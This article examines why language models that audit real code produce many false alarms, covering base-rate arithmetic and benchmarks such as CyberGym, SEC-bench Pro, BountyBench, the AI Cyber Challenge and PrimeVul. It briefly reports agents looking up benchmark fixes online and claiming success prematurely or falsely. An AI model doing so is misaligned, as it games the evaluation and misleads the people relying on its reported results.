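# False alarms and weak exploits when language models audit real code with no known vulnerability

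## Auditing code in which no flaw is known

A code audit is a search through a program's source code for flaws that an attacker could use. People have long done this by hand, with some help from static analysers, which are programs that look for flaws by fixed rules without running the code. Large language models now do part of the work, often as agents that can read files, run commands and choose their next step over a long session. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's Codex Security, which analyses whole code repositories; Google's Big Sleep, which helped to identify critical vulnerabilities in the database SQLite; and Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic reports has found thousands of vulnerabilities.

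In an audit, a model receives a current codebase as its developers ship it and an instruction to report vulnerabilities. Nobody has planted a flaw or knows whether one exists, so there is no answer key. A known-vulnerability benchmark instead tests the model on code with a documented or planted flaw and scores it by whether it finds that flaw. Language models have looked considerably better on such benchmarks than in audits. Part of the gap comes from the design of the two settings, regardless of how well the model understands code.

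### The claim and its sources

Lee and colleagues put the weakness in audits into one sentence of their related-work section. Earlier evaluations, they write, reported "high false-positive rates and weak PoC generation" when language models worked on "real-world targets without known vulnerabilities". PoC stands for proof of concept, an input or program that makes a claimed flaw show itself. (In the May 2026 version of their own benchmark, which asks agents for exactly such inputs, no agent succeeded on as many as 40% of the tasks.)

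*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed eight models 228 labelled pieces of code, 30 of them from real projects, and asked whether each piece contained one named type of weakness. *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gave 14 models 386 vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each, and found that the models were only slightly better than chance at telling which code was vulnerable.

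Neither team audited unmodified code. Both had a label for every item, and both asked the models for answers in words rather than a proof of concept. The two papers do support the narrower point that the models of 2023 and early 2024 often called harmless code vulnerable. Ullah and colleagues saw them flag code whose flaw the developers had already fixed. A repaired function is in some sense a real target without a known vulnerability, and that may be the reading Lee and colleagues had in mind. But it is a single function or a shortened file, chosen because it used to have a flaw, and searching a whole project is a different task.

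The two citations give only indirect support to the part of the claim about false positives, and none to the part about proofs of concept. The claim may still be true, but the evidence has to come from people who ran models on current projects and checked the results, and from tests that asked for a working exploit. *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026) still draws on the older results of Steenhoek and colleagues for its account of where language models fail at this work.

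### Findings, false findings and how to count them

A bug is any defect in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that lets an attacker do something the software's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files. Developers seldom write those rules down in full, and Steenhoek and colleagues call an application's security policy "often implicit". If a drawing program crashes on a damaged image, the crash is a bug. Whether it is also a vulnerability depends on whether the program is meant to withstand images from strangers, and competent people can disagree about that. Builders of detection tools often don't define a vulnerability either. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) compares its own tool with several others and notes that three of them work with no such definition.

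A finding is a single claim by a tool or model that a piece of code is vulnerable. An oracle decides whether the finding is right, and can be an answer key, a crash detector, or an expert who reads the code. A proof of concept gives the oracle something to run. An exploit goes further by using the flaw to gain something for the attacker, such as control of the victim's machine, and is harder to write. A crash alone proves that the code has a bug, but not necessarily that the bug is a vulnerability.

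A false positive is a finding that turns out not to be a vulnerability. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) defines it more operationally as a reported vulnerability that matches no issue in the answer key and that nobody can validate by exploiting it or by observing the program enter a wrong state. An audit of code with no known flaw has no answer key, so under this definition a finding that nobody manages to validate counts as a false positive even if it is real. The number of false positives therefore depends partly on how hard the checkers tried to validate the findings.

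Four measures follow from these counts, and they differ mainly in what stands below the line.

| Measure | Share | Available in an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Existing vulnerabilities that the tool finds | No, because nobody knows the full set |
| Precision | Findings that are real | Yes, once someone has checked the findings |
| False discovery rate | Findings that are false (one minus precision) | Yes, on the same condition |
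| False positive rate | Harmless items that the tool flags | No, because nobody has established which items are harmless |

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures recall on 265 known vulnerabilities. For the same tools on current projects, it reports false discovery rates instead of comparing recall.

Press reports use these terms less carefully. DZone, a website for software developers, described a test in which two coding agents searched eleven open-source web applications, and gave one of them, Claude Code, a "14% true positive rate". The 14% is the agent's precision, the share of its findings that were real (46 findings). True positive rate is another name for recall, so the phrase would mean that the agent found 14% of all the vulnerabilities in those applications, which nobody could have known. The article's figure of 86% false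 positives is a false discovery rate, the share of findings that were false. A reader who takes it for a false positive rate will think the agent flagged 86 of every 100 harmless functions. It flagged far fewer, since 46 real findings at 14% precision imply about 280 false ones. If the applications had contained 50,000 harmless functions in total (an invented figure, for scale), and each false finding had concerned a different one, the false positive rate would have been below 0.6%.

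### Why rare flaws make most findings false

A tool can flag almost no harmless code and still be wrong nearly every time it flags something. This happens when the base rate, the share of cases in which there is something to detect, is very low. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that watch computers for signs of an attack. He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits such a system's performance.

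In a project of 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% would find 8 of the vulnerable functions and flag about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision would be just under 4%, with 8 real vulnerabilities among about 208 findings. A developer who read them all would go through about 26 reports for each real vulnerability.

On a benchmark of 100 vulnerable functions and 100 fixed ones, the same detector would flag 80 of the vulnerable functions and 2 of the fixed ones, for a precision of 98%. Its recall and false positive rate are the same as before, so the precision changed only because the mix of code did.

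*Language ID in the Wild* (2020), a paper about collecting web pages in rare languages, gives the general formula, since a page in a rare language poses the same problem as a vulnerable function in a large project. With *x* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{xr}{xr + (1-x)f}$$

Precision is one half when true findings and false alarms are equal in number, which happens when the false-alarm rate *f* equals *xr* / (1 − *x*). With a base rate *x* of 0.1% and a recall *r* of 80%, this rate is about 0.08%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,250 harmless functions. The detector in the example would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of 25 for half its findings to be real. Better recall would hardly help, since finding all 10 vulnerable functions while still flagging 2% of the rest would raise precision only from just under 4% to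 just under 5%.

In the table below, the detector always has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and only the number of vulnerable functions among 10,000 changes.

| Vulnerable functions | Real findings | False findings | Precision | False positive rate at which half the findings are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 198 | 29% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 200 | 4% | 0.08% |
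| 5 | 4 | 200 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.4% | 0.008% |

Read from top to bottom, the table also shows what happens to a project over time as its developers fix the vulnerabilities people report. Each fix removes a possible real finding but doesn't reduce the number of false ones, so precision falls even though the detector hasn't got worse. Two maintainers can therefore form opposite opinions of the same tool, because one maintains neglected code and the other maintains code that experts have examined for years. In practice, precision probably falls faster than the table shows, because the vulnerabilities that survive many rounds of fixes tend to be harder to find, so recall should fall as well.

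*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* reports false positive rates between 15% and 46% for the frontier models it tested on single functions, far above 0.08%. At 15%, with recall still at 80%, the project of 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, would yield 8 real findings and about 1,500 false ones. The paper argues for specialised security models, and the one it ranks first had a false positive rate of 9.7% and a precision of 90.4% on the test. Those figures, together with its published F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), imply a recall of about 84% and a test set in which slightly more than half the functions were vulnerable. With the same error rates, the model's precision on the 10,000-function project would be about 0.9%.

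Researchers have tried to make the share of vulnerable code in test sets more realistic. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) added harmless functions from projects' version histories to a previously balanced set. UniXcoder, a smaller model pre-trained on code, had the best F1 score on the enlarged set, 0.46, ahead of the large language models in the comparison. Accuracy is close to worthless as a measure for this task. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) retrained older neural detectors on data with a realistic share of vulnerable code, and two of them reached 99% accuracy with zero precision and recall. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) explains how that can happen. If one item in 100 is vulnerable,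 a detector that labels everything secure is right 99 times out of 100 but finds no vulnerabilities.

Precision and recall are better measures, but they also don't carry over to real code if the test set has a much higher share of vulnerable items. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns of this and recommends that researchers discuss false positives in relation to the base rate of harmless cases, so readers can estimate how much work the false alarms will cause.

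The calculation's figure of 10 in 10,000 is an illustration, since nobody knows the base rate of a codebase that nobody has fully searched. An agent also reads only some files, drops most of its suspicions and reports a few dozen findings, rather than judging every function with a fixed chance of error. Its false positive rate per function can therefore be far below the 15% or more that models show when given functions one at a time. But the number of vulnerabilities in the code still limits precision, because it caps the number of real findings. In a project with ten vulnerabilities, an agent that finds them all falls below a precision of one half with its eleventh false finding.

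### What a benchmark gives away

The mix of code is only part of the difference between an audit and a benchmark built on known flaws. Every item in such a benchmark contains a flaw, so "nothing here" is never the right answer, whereas in an audit it is right for nearly every file and sometimes for the whole project.

The extreme case is a test set without harmless code. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) used only vulnerable functions, and its metrics section notes that false positives therefore cannot occur and precision equals 1.0 "by construction". This is a legitimate way to measure recall, but a program that labeled every function vulnerable would get a perfect score, and its precision on the project of 10,000 functions would be 0.1%.

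Testing on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "vulnerable". Steenhoek and colleagues scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions and the share of repaired functions that a model gets right. Always answering "vulnerable" gets 50% on this measure, and their models scored between 50% and 55%. But half the functions in such a test are flawed, and someone has already picked out the few worth looking at from the thousands around them.

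Many benchmarks also reveal what the flaw is or where it lies. Ullah and colleagues named the type of weakness in the prompt. Lee and colleagues criticise several earlier benchmarks on this ground, including the first SEC-bench, a predecessor of their own benchmark. It gave the agent a sanitizer report, the output of a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, which can contain the function names and line numbers on the path to the flaw. CyberGym supplies a written description of the vulnerability. It also relies on fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed input straight into one component, so an agent can keep altering the input until something crashes without working out how an outsider would reach that component. A security engineer starting on unfamiliar code has none of this information or tooling. SEC-bench Pro omits most of it, but its task still specifies the type of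 vulnerability and the source files to review.

Li and colleagues make a related criticism of several studies presented as project-level, which extracted only the functions connected with the lines changed by a known fix. They argue that such a test cannot show how many false positives a tool would produce on a whole project, because it leaves out most of the code that could trigger a false alarm.

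A hint about a flaw's location has the same effect as a higher base rate. Suppose the detector from the earlier example is told that exactly one of the 50 functions in a certain file is vulnerable. The base rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. On average, the detector now produces 0.8 real findings and about one false one, so its precision is 45%, compared with 4% on the whole project, even though it is no better at reading code. It could do better still by reporting only the function it rates most likely to be vulnerable, but in a file with no flaw, that strategy would always produce a false finding.

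The wording of the request may have the same effect. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* finds that models lean towards answering "vulnerable" when the question is about security, and attributes this to training data that over-represents vulnerable code. The explanation is plausible, though other causes would produce the same pattern. This tendency raises the score on a benchmark made up of flawed code, but in an audit, where almost all of the code is harmless, it produces false findings in proportion to the amount of harmless code.

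The oracles differ too, and the benchmark's is not always the more reliable, because answer keys contain mistakes. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* reports a manual check of 60 functions that developers had changed while fixing a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of confirmed vulnerabilities. Ten of the functions did not contain the flaw. Developers had merely edited them in the same fix, or they called the function that was at fault. A model that correctly judged one of those ten harmless would have been marked wrong.

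An answer key can also omit real vulnerabilities, because benchmark code is usually an old version of a real program and can contain flaws besides the one listed. Lee and colleagues note that agents working on CyberGym produced proofs of concept for previously unknown flaws and for others that an earlier patch had only partly fixed. An input passes CyberGym only if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one, so a proof of concept for a different flaw is counted as a failure if the repair did not affect that flaw, even though the flaw is real.

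An audit of code with no known flaw has no answer key, so each finding has to be settled by a crash or an expert. Expert time is scarce, so some findings are never settled. Some teams count these as false and others leave them out, a choice that can greatly raise or lower the false discovery rate. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that the assessment methods were often incomparable.

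## Benchmarks built on known vulnerabilities

When a flaw is already known, software can check most of what experts have to judge in an audit. A benchmark includes an input that triggers the flaw and a patch that removes it, so it can run an agent's proof of concept on the program before and after the patch and compare the results. CyberGym, SEC-bench Pro and BountyBench are all based on this idea, but they give the agent quite different information at the start.

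### Where the flaws come from and what counts as success

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs, feeding them large numbers of random inputs and recording the ones that make them fail. All the vulnerabilities are memory errors, nearly all in C and C++ code. The median codebase has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines.

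In the main task, the agent receives the code as it stood before the fix, a compiled program and a short description of the flaw. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on each fix. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and typically give the type of flaw, its cause and its approximate location. The agent can try inputs and watch the result. It succeeds if an input triggers the sanitizer in the old version but not in the fixed one.

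When CyberGym first appeared, in June 2025, the best score on the full set was 11.9%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later revision of the paper reported 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full set and, on a random subset of 300 tasks, 22.0% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Those models are several generations old. Developers now publish CyberGym scores for their own models, which makes comparisons awkward. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), for example, tests open models in one common configuration and lists them beside closed models whose scores come from their developers. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the testing to the whole sequence from discovering a vulnerability to repairing it.

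Lee and colleagues chose harder targets for SEC-bench Pro. Of its 344 flaws, 137 are in the Linux kernel, 103 in V8 and 104 in SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The agent is given the source files to review, the type of vulnerability and the kind of error it should produce. It gets no description of the flaw, may not use a fuzzer and has 90 minutes. The grader runs each proof of concept on the vulnerable version, the patched version and the latest one, and a language model then judges from the logs whether the crash comes from the intended flaw. Lee and colleagues checked by hand every verdict that could have hidden a mistake.

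Scores have risen since the May 2026 version. In a later version, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 tasks (58.4%), including 77% of those on Linux, 48% on V8 and 44% on SpiderMonkey. Codex with the previous model, GPT-5.4, solved 39%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31%, largely because it kept running out of time. In the runs it finished, its success rate was between 58% and 91%, depending on the target. None of the three open-weight models solved more than 4%. OpenAI has since used the benchmark on GPT-5.6, and stronger models have followed, so 58.4% is best read as a lower bound for late 2026.

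*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws from 25 systems. Organisations had paid outsiders between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each one. Many of the flaws cause no crash. In one, a customer of a web platform could delete someone else's project without any sign of error. The agent therefore has to write a working exploit. It passes if the exploit succeeds on the current version and fails on a version with the flaw patched.

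Lee and colleagues list a fourth benchmark, ZeroDayBench, among those that people assembled by hand from real CVEs. Its name could mislead, because a zero-day is a flaw that the developers don't yet know about. The graders know about the flaws in ZeroDayBench, though the agent may not.

### How much a hint is worth

Wang and colleagues tested agents with four levels of information. At level 0 the agent has only the code. Level 1, the main task, adds the description of the flaw, which is about two dozen words long. Level 2 adds the stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at the moment of the crash, and level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code. GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of the tasks at level 0, 9.4% at level 1, and many more at levels 2 and 3.

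Part of that gain may come from the grading. At level 0 the agent can look for any flaw but gets credit only for the listed one, so an agent that finds a different flaw usually fails. The gain is also less certain for flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended, which the model could not have seen in training. Of these 142 flaws, it reproduced 5 at level 0 and 8 at level 1, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion.

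BountyBench shows a much wider gap. In its Detect task, the agent gets the code, the running system and any logins it needs, and must find a flaw for itself. In the Exploit task, it also gets the original bug report and a script that checks for one particular outcome. In the Patch task, it gets the details of the flaw and must repair the code. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. In the table below, "Custom" means a simple agent that Zhang, Ji and colleagues built around a model.

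| Agent (May 2025) | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Custom, o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

All eight agents did far better once they knew the target. GPT-4.1 detected none of the 40 flaws but exploited 22 of them when it had the report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected 2 and exploited 27. These agents could evidently write exploits for flaws they could not find. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the Exploit task also specifies the exact outcome to produce and supplies details such as account identifiers.

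When Zhang, Ji and colleagues told the agents only the category of weakness, the combined value of the flaws the agents detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705, though a few large rewards can change that total a lot. The researchers suggest that naming the category is like spending more computation on the search, since an agent could in principle be prompted with each of the fewer than 1,000 standard categories in turn. In an audit, though, nearly all of those prompts would name a weakness that the code doesn't have, and each would give the agent another chance to report a flaw that isn't there.

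An agent that knows where a flaw is does not always need a written report. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave their agent the code locations of 203 CyberGym flaws, without descriptions or stack traces. Conventional analysis tools identified the functions leading to each location and, after each failed attempt, showed the agent which code its input had reached. The agent solved 42% with DeepSeek 3.1, a model that otherwise did poorly on the task, and 64.6% with DeepSeek 3.2. Both rates were higher than those of agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the description and stack trace. Because the models and tools differed as well as the hints, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the report. It does suggest that much of the difficulty is in working out how an input can reach the flawed line, which a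 24-word description seldom explains.

Choosing which code to show a model also gives it a hint. In *ChainVul*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,000 vulnerabilities and marked the statements that matter for each. They then used those marks to select the code that a model would read, a median of about 2,200 tokens (short pieces of text). All four models they tested improved, by up to 13% on F1 score. Nobody could select code this way in an audit, because it depends on already knowing the flaw.

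Agents sometimes find a benchmark's answers online. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, the Codex agents had internet access, and GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks. Lee and colleagues found in the logs that agents had opened the exact fix for a flaw or, in one case, downloaded the original triggering program. In the final offline runs, GPT-5.5 solved 106. The grading had also changed, so the difference of 16 doesn't precisely measure how much the online answers helped.

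### The same systems with and without a known target

Wang and colleagues also ran agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 under level 0 conditions on the latest versions of 431 projects, which together had 1,748 programs the agents could feed inputs to. GPT-4.1 triggered 16 crashes and GPT-5 triggered 56. By manual analysis, Wang and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4.1 had found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 had found 22, including 4 that both models found.

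GPT-4.1 found one new flaw for every 62 projects, and GPT-5 found one for every 20. OSS-Fuzz had been testing the same projects continuously, so the easiest memory errors were probably gone. Several crashes can share one cause, so the difference between the 56 crashes and the 22 vulnerabilities is not a count of false positives. A false discovery rate can't be calculated from this run either, because it counted only inputs that caused a crash, not flaws that an agent merely asserted. On the main benchmark, agents repeatedly claimed success prematurely or incorrectly.

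The largest trial of both settings at once was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered fully automatic systems that spent about 143 hours searching open-source projects for flaws and repairing the flaws they found. Each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The systems combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, in varying proportions, so the results can't be attributed to the models alone.

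The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws in the code for the final, most of them written by hand and modelled on earlier flaws. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of these, or 86%, and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%. In the final, they also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the competition's records, counts 25 such flaws, in 10 projects.

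The 86% detection rate covers only planted flaws. An equivalent rate can't be calculated for the unplanted ones because nobody knows how many there were. The organisers planted no flaws in eight challenges, so any flaw a system found there would be new.

The planted flaws also seem to have been fairly easy to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same code under good conditions and found 34 of the 63. The finalists found 22 that these fuzzers missed, but 15 of those were in challenges where the system was told which recent change to the code it should examine. The changes that held planted flaws ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while the projects ran from 16,000 to 4.9 million, so this information spared the systems much of the searching an auditor would normally do. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that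 the flaws planted in his project were "rather straight forward". He suspected that the main obstacle was the large number of other issues, some real and some not, that the tools reported alongside them.

Outside engineers then checked the unplanted findings. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that they reproduced all 27 candidates, but some turned out not to be security problems. The document library Apache POI, for instance, warns its users to expect any kind of exception when it processes a file, so an exception there is not a vulnerability. Developers had already fixed some of the other bugs, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one. The totals of 18, 25 and 27 probably come from different stages of this checking.

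### What a wrong submission cost

The AI Cyber Challenge put a price on wrong answers, which few benchmarks do. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the winning team, gives the score for each challenge as

$$\text{score} = A \times (V + P + S + B)$$

where *V* stands for the points for demonstrated flaws, *P* for patches, *S* for verdicts on reports from static analysers and *B* for correctly linking findings that concern the same flaw. The accuracy multiplier *A* depends on the share *r* of a team's submissions that were right. By Zhang, Park and colleagues' account, a team that was right half the time lost 6% of its points on a challenge, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Those figures fit the curve

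$$A = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

which is very lenient. If it holds further down, a system that was right 14% of the time, like the coding agent in DZone's test, would have kept about 45% of its points. A maintainer who received the same submissions would have read six wrong ones for each right one.

The rule was lenient, but it still affected the ranking. Theori, with 61.8% of its proofs and 31.7% of its patches correct, lost 16.3 points and dropped from second place to third. Most teams got more than 80% of their proofs right. That is high compared with the precision of audits, but a proof here was an input that had to make the program misbehave, and teams could test it before submitting it.

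One small part of the contest tested whether systems could recognise a false finding. The organisers sent out 13 reports in the format that static analysers use, 5 of them deliberately invalid. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got 9 and 10 of the 13 right. Always answering "valid" would have got 8 right. Team Atlanta, the overall winner, accepted a report only if it matched a flaw the team had demonstrated, and still accepted 2 of the 5 invalid ones. Thirteen reports are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results do not suggest that the systems of 2025 were good at recognising false findings.

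### Real flaws that count as errors

Wang and colleagues' agents produced 759 inputs, across 60 projects, that crashed the repaired version of a program and therefore counted as failures. When Wang and colleagues tried these inputs on the latest versions, 35 still caused a crash, revealing 9 unreported vulnerabilities that had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. In 18 other cases, the crash showed that the developers' original fix was incomplete, and Wang and colleagues corrected the benchmark.

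BountyBench has the same limitation, since its Detect task covers only the flaws its builders have added. An exploit for an unlisted flaw can still pass if it visibly damages the system, for example by taking a server down or deleting data, but otherwise it fails. This lowers Detect scores by an unknown amount, which should grow as agents get better at finding flaws that people have missed.

A strict rule can also reject valid answers about the flaw that *is* listed. Lee and colleagues regraded all their runs under two simpler rules. The looser one accepts any crash of the vulnerable version. The stricter one, modelled on CyberGym's, also requires the repaired version to run cleanly. For GPT-5.5, the tasks solved come to:

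| Grading rule | Solved, of 344 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash of the vulnerable version | 242 | 70% |
| Crash before the patch, clean run after it | 110 | 32% |
| Crash that people attributed to the listed flaw | 201 | 58% |

The agent's work is the same in all three rows. The stricter rule rejected 204 of 464 valid successes across all the agents. In many of these cases, the input triggered the right flaw, but the repaired program stopped with an ordinary error or ran into a related bug. Lee and colleagues' version of the rule requires a normal exit, whereas Wang and colleagues require only that the sanitizer report no error, so CyberGym itself may reject fewer valid answers. The loss was largest for the strongest agents, so such a rule can hide progress.

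### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

The table's first row shows the opposite error. Of GPT-5.5's 242 crashes, 41 were unrelated to the flaw it was supposed to find. Tests that require only a written verdict are even more prone to this error, because there is no crash to examine.

Sun and colleagues rank the usual ways of grading such verdicts by strictness. The most lenient accepts any statement that the code is vulnerable. Others require the right location or the right category of weakness. All three fail on the paper's worked example, a function that fetches message headers from a news server. The function can crash because it uses the result of a memory request that failed. It can also crash because a different variable, which the patch doesn't touch, may be empty. Both faults belong to the same category and can appear on the same line, so all three methods can credit a model with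 finding the first fault when it reported only the second.

Comparing the model's reasoning with a reference explanation step by step would catch this, but it would also fail a model that reached the right cause by another route. Sun and colleagues therefore record a "root cause chain" for each flaw, made up of the statements involved and the conditions under which the fault arises, spreads and takes effect. In the example, the conditions are that the memory function returns an empty value, a particular variable receives it, and the program later uses that variable. A report has to identify this cause but may trace it in either direction. By their own measurement, matching on root causes made the marking about 30% more accurate. A manual check found that the chains contained only 87.8% of the key statements.

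This stricter matching can't help with unlisted flaws, and may make that problem worse. According to the paper, the second fault in the news-server example is real. A model that reported it would now be marked as having missed the target, although a maintainer would presumably want to know about it.

A proof of concept can also earn credit without showing a vulnerability. At one stage, Lee and colleagues ran every Linux proof with full administrator rights. An administrator gains little by crashing a machine, since they can already shut it down. When Lee and colleagues replayed GPT-5.5's 73 successes on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, 49 failed without those rights. The final grading ran each proof with the rights that the flaw's description assumes. Working under these conditions, GPT-5.5 solved 78 of the 98 tasks involving flaws that an ordinary user should be able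 to trigger.

### What a high score establishes

These benchmarks are good evidence about the second half of the older claim, that language models are weak at producing proofs of concept. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. GPT-5.5 solved more than half of the SEC-bench Pro tasks without a report, averaging between 20 and 30 minutes per task. The claim no longer describes the best models on memory errors when they are told which files to search and what type of flaw to look for. The same skill is useful in triage, to check whether a reported flaw can be triggered.

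The scores also give some indication of how well models find new flaws. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on CyberGym's known flaws and on current projects, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models are weak evidence for that, though a positive relationship is plausible. During the work on SEC-bench Pro, agents came across two previously unknown flaws in V8, and Google paid $20,000 for one of them.

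A task counts as solved if one candidate proof works, however many fail, so the score doesn't reflect the number of wrong answers. On V8, GPT-5.5 submitted 100 candidates and solved 49 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 927 and solved 23. Across all agents and targets, Lee and colleagues' grader judged almost 4,000 candidates, of which 469, about 12%, were valid. Many of the rest were unfinished drafts, so 88% is not the false discovery rate a maintainer would face.

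## Tests on code whose flaw has been fixed

Measuring a false positive rate requires code already known to be harmless. A security fix comes close to providing this, because it removes a known flaw from a function. A paired test shows a model the versions from before and after the fix separately and asks whether each is vulnerable. If the model reports the old flaw in the fixed version, the report is false, and no expert has to judge it. The two versions are usually almost identical, so a model can't do well just by recognising the project or the kind of work the function does.

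### PrimeVul and its four outcomes

The best-known set of pairs is PrimeVul, which Ding, Fu and colleagues built from the repair histories of C and C++ projects (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024). Each of its 5,480 pairs contains a vulnerable version and a repaired version that share at least 80% of their text. A model can get both versions right, call both vulnerable, call both harmless, or get both wrong.

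| Model and prompt | Both right | Both "vulnerable" | Both "harmless" | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two worked examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5, two worked examples | 5.7% | 13.8% | 77.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

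GPT-4 gave the vulnerable and fixed versions the same verdict in 93% of pairs with worked examples and in 79% with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 did so about as often, but its usual verdict was "harmless". GPT-4 wrongly flagged 73% of the fixed versions under the first prompt and 63% under the second (the sum of the "both vulnerable" and "both wrong" columns). It flagged the vulnerable versions only slightly more often, at 77% and 67%.

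Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not even beat random guessing. That is true of the first column, but the comparison is a little unfair, as Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, show. Suppose a program ignores the code and flags each function with probability *p*. It gets both versions right in *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs, and both wrong equally often. With *p* at one half, that is 25% of pairs. With *p* at 0.9 it is only 9%, although the program knows no less about the code. Subtracting the pairs with both verdicts wrong from those with both right removes this effect:

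$$\text{net score} = \text{both right} - \text{both wrong} = \text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

A guesser's expected net score is zero, whatever its *p*. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored a net 4.6 points, which is slightly better than a guesser but not by enough to be of practical use.

PrimeVul also has a larger unpaired test set, with 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 harmless ones. On this set, Ding and colleagues adjusted several small models they had trained for the task to flag at most 0.5% of the harmless functions. The best model then missed 89% of the vulnerable ones. At that setting, it would find about 78 flaws and raise up to 126 false alarms. Its precision would be about 38%, even though vulnerable functions are far more common in this set than in the earlier example, where they made up 10 in 10,000.

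These tests also depend on accurate labels. When three of the researchers checked samples of 50 functions labelled vulnerable, up to 92% of PrimeVul's labels were right, depending on the labelling method. In most of the older collections they compared it with, between 24% and 60% were right.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models through the developers' interfaces and another 61 open models on their own hardware. Their main test used 1,000 pairs of functions from PrimeVul, OSS-Fuzz and other CVE fixes. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted. The false positive rate and net score in the table below are calculated from the published outcomes.

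| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong | False positive rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 57% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 55% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 72% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 56% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 84% | 9.2 |
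| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 45% | 6.8 |
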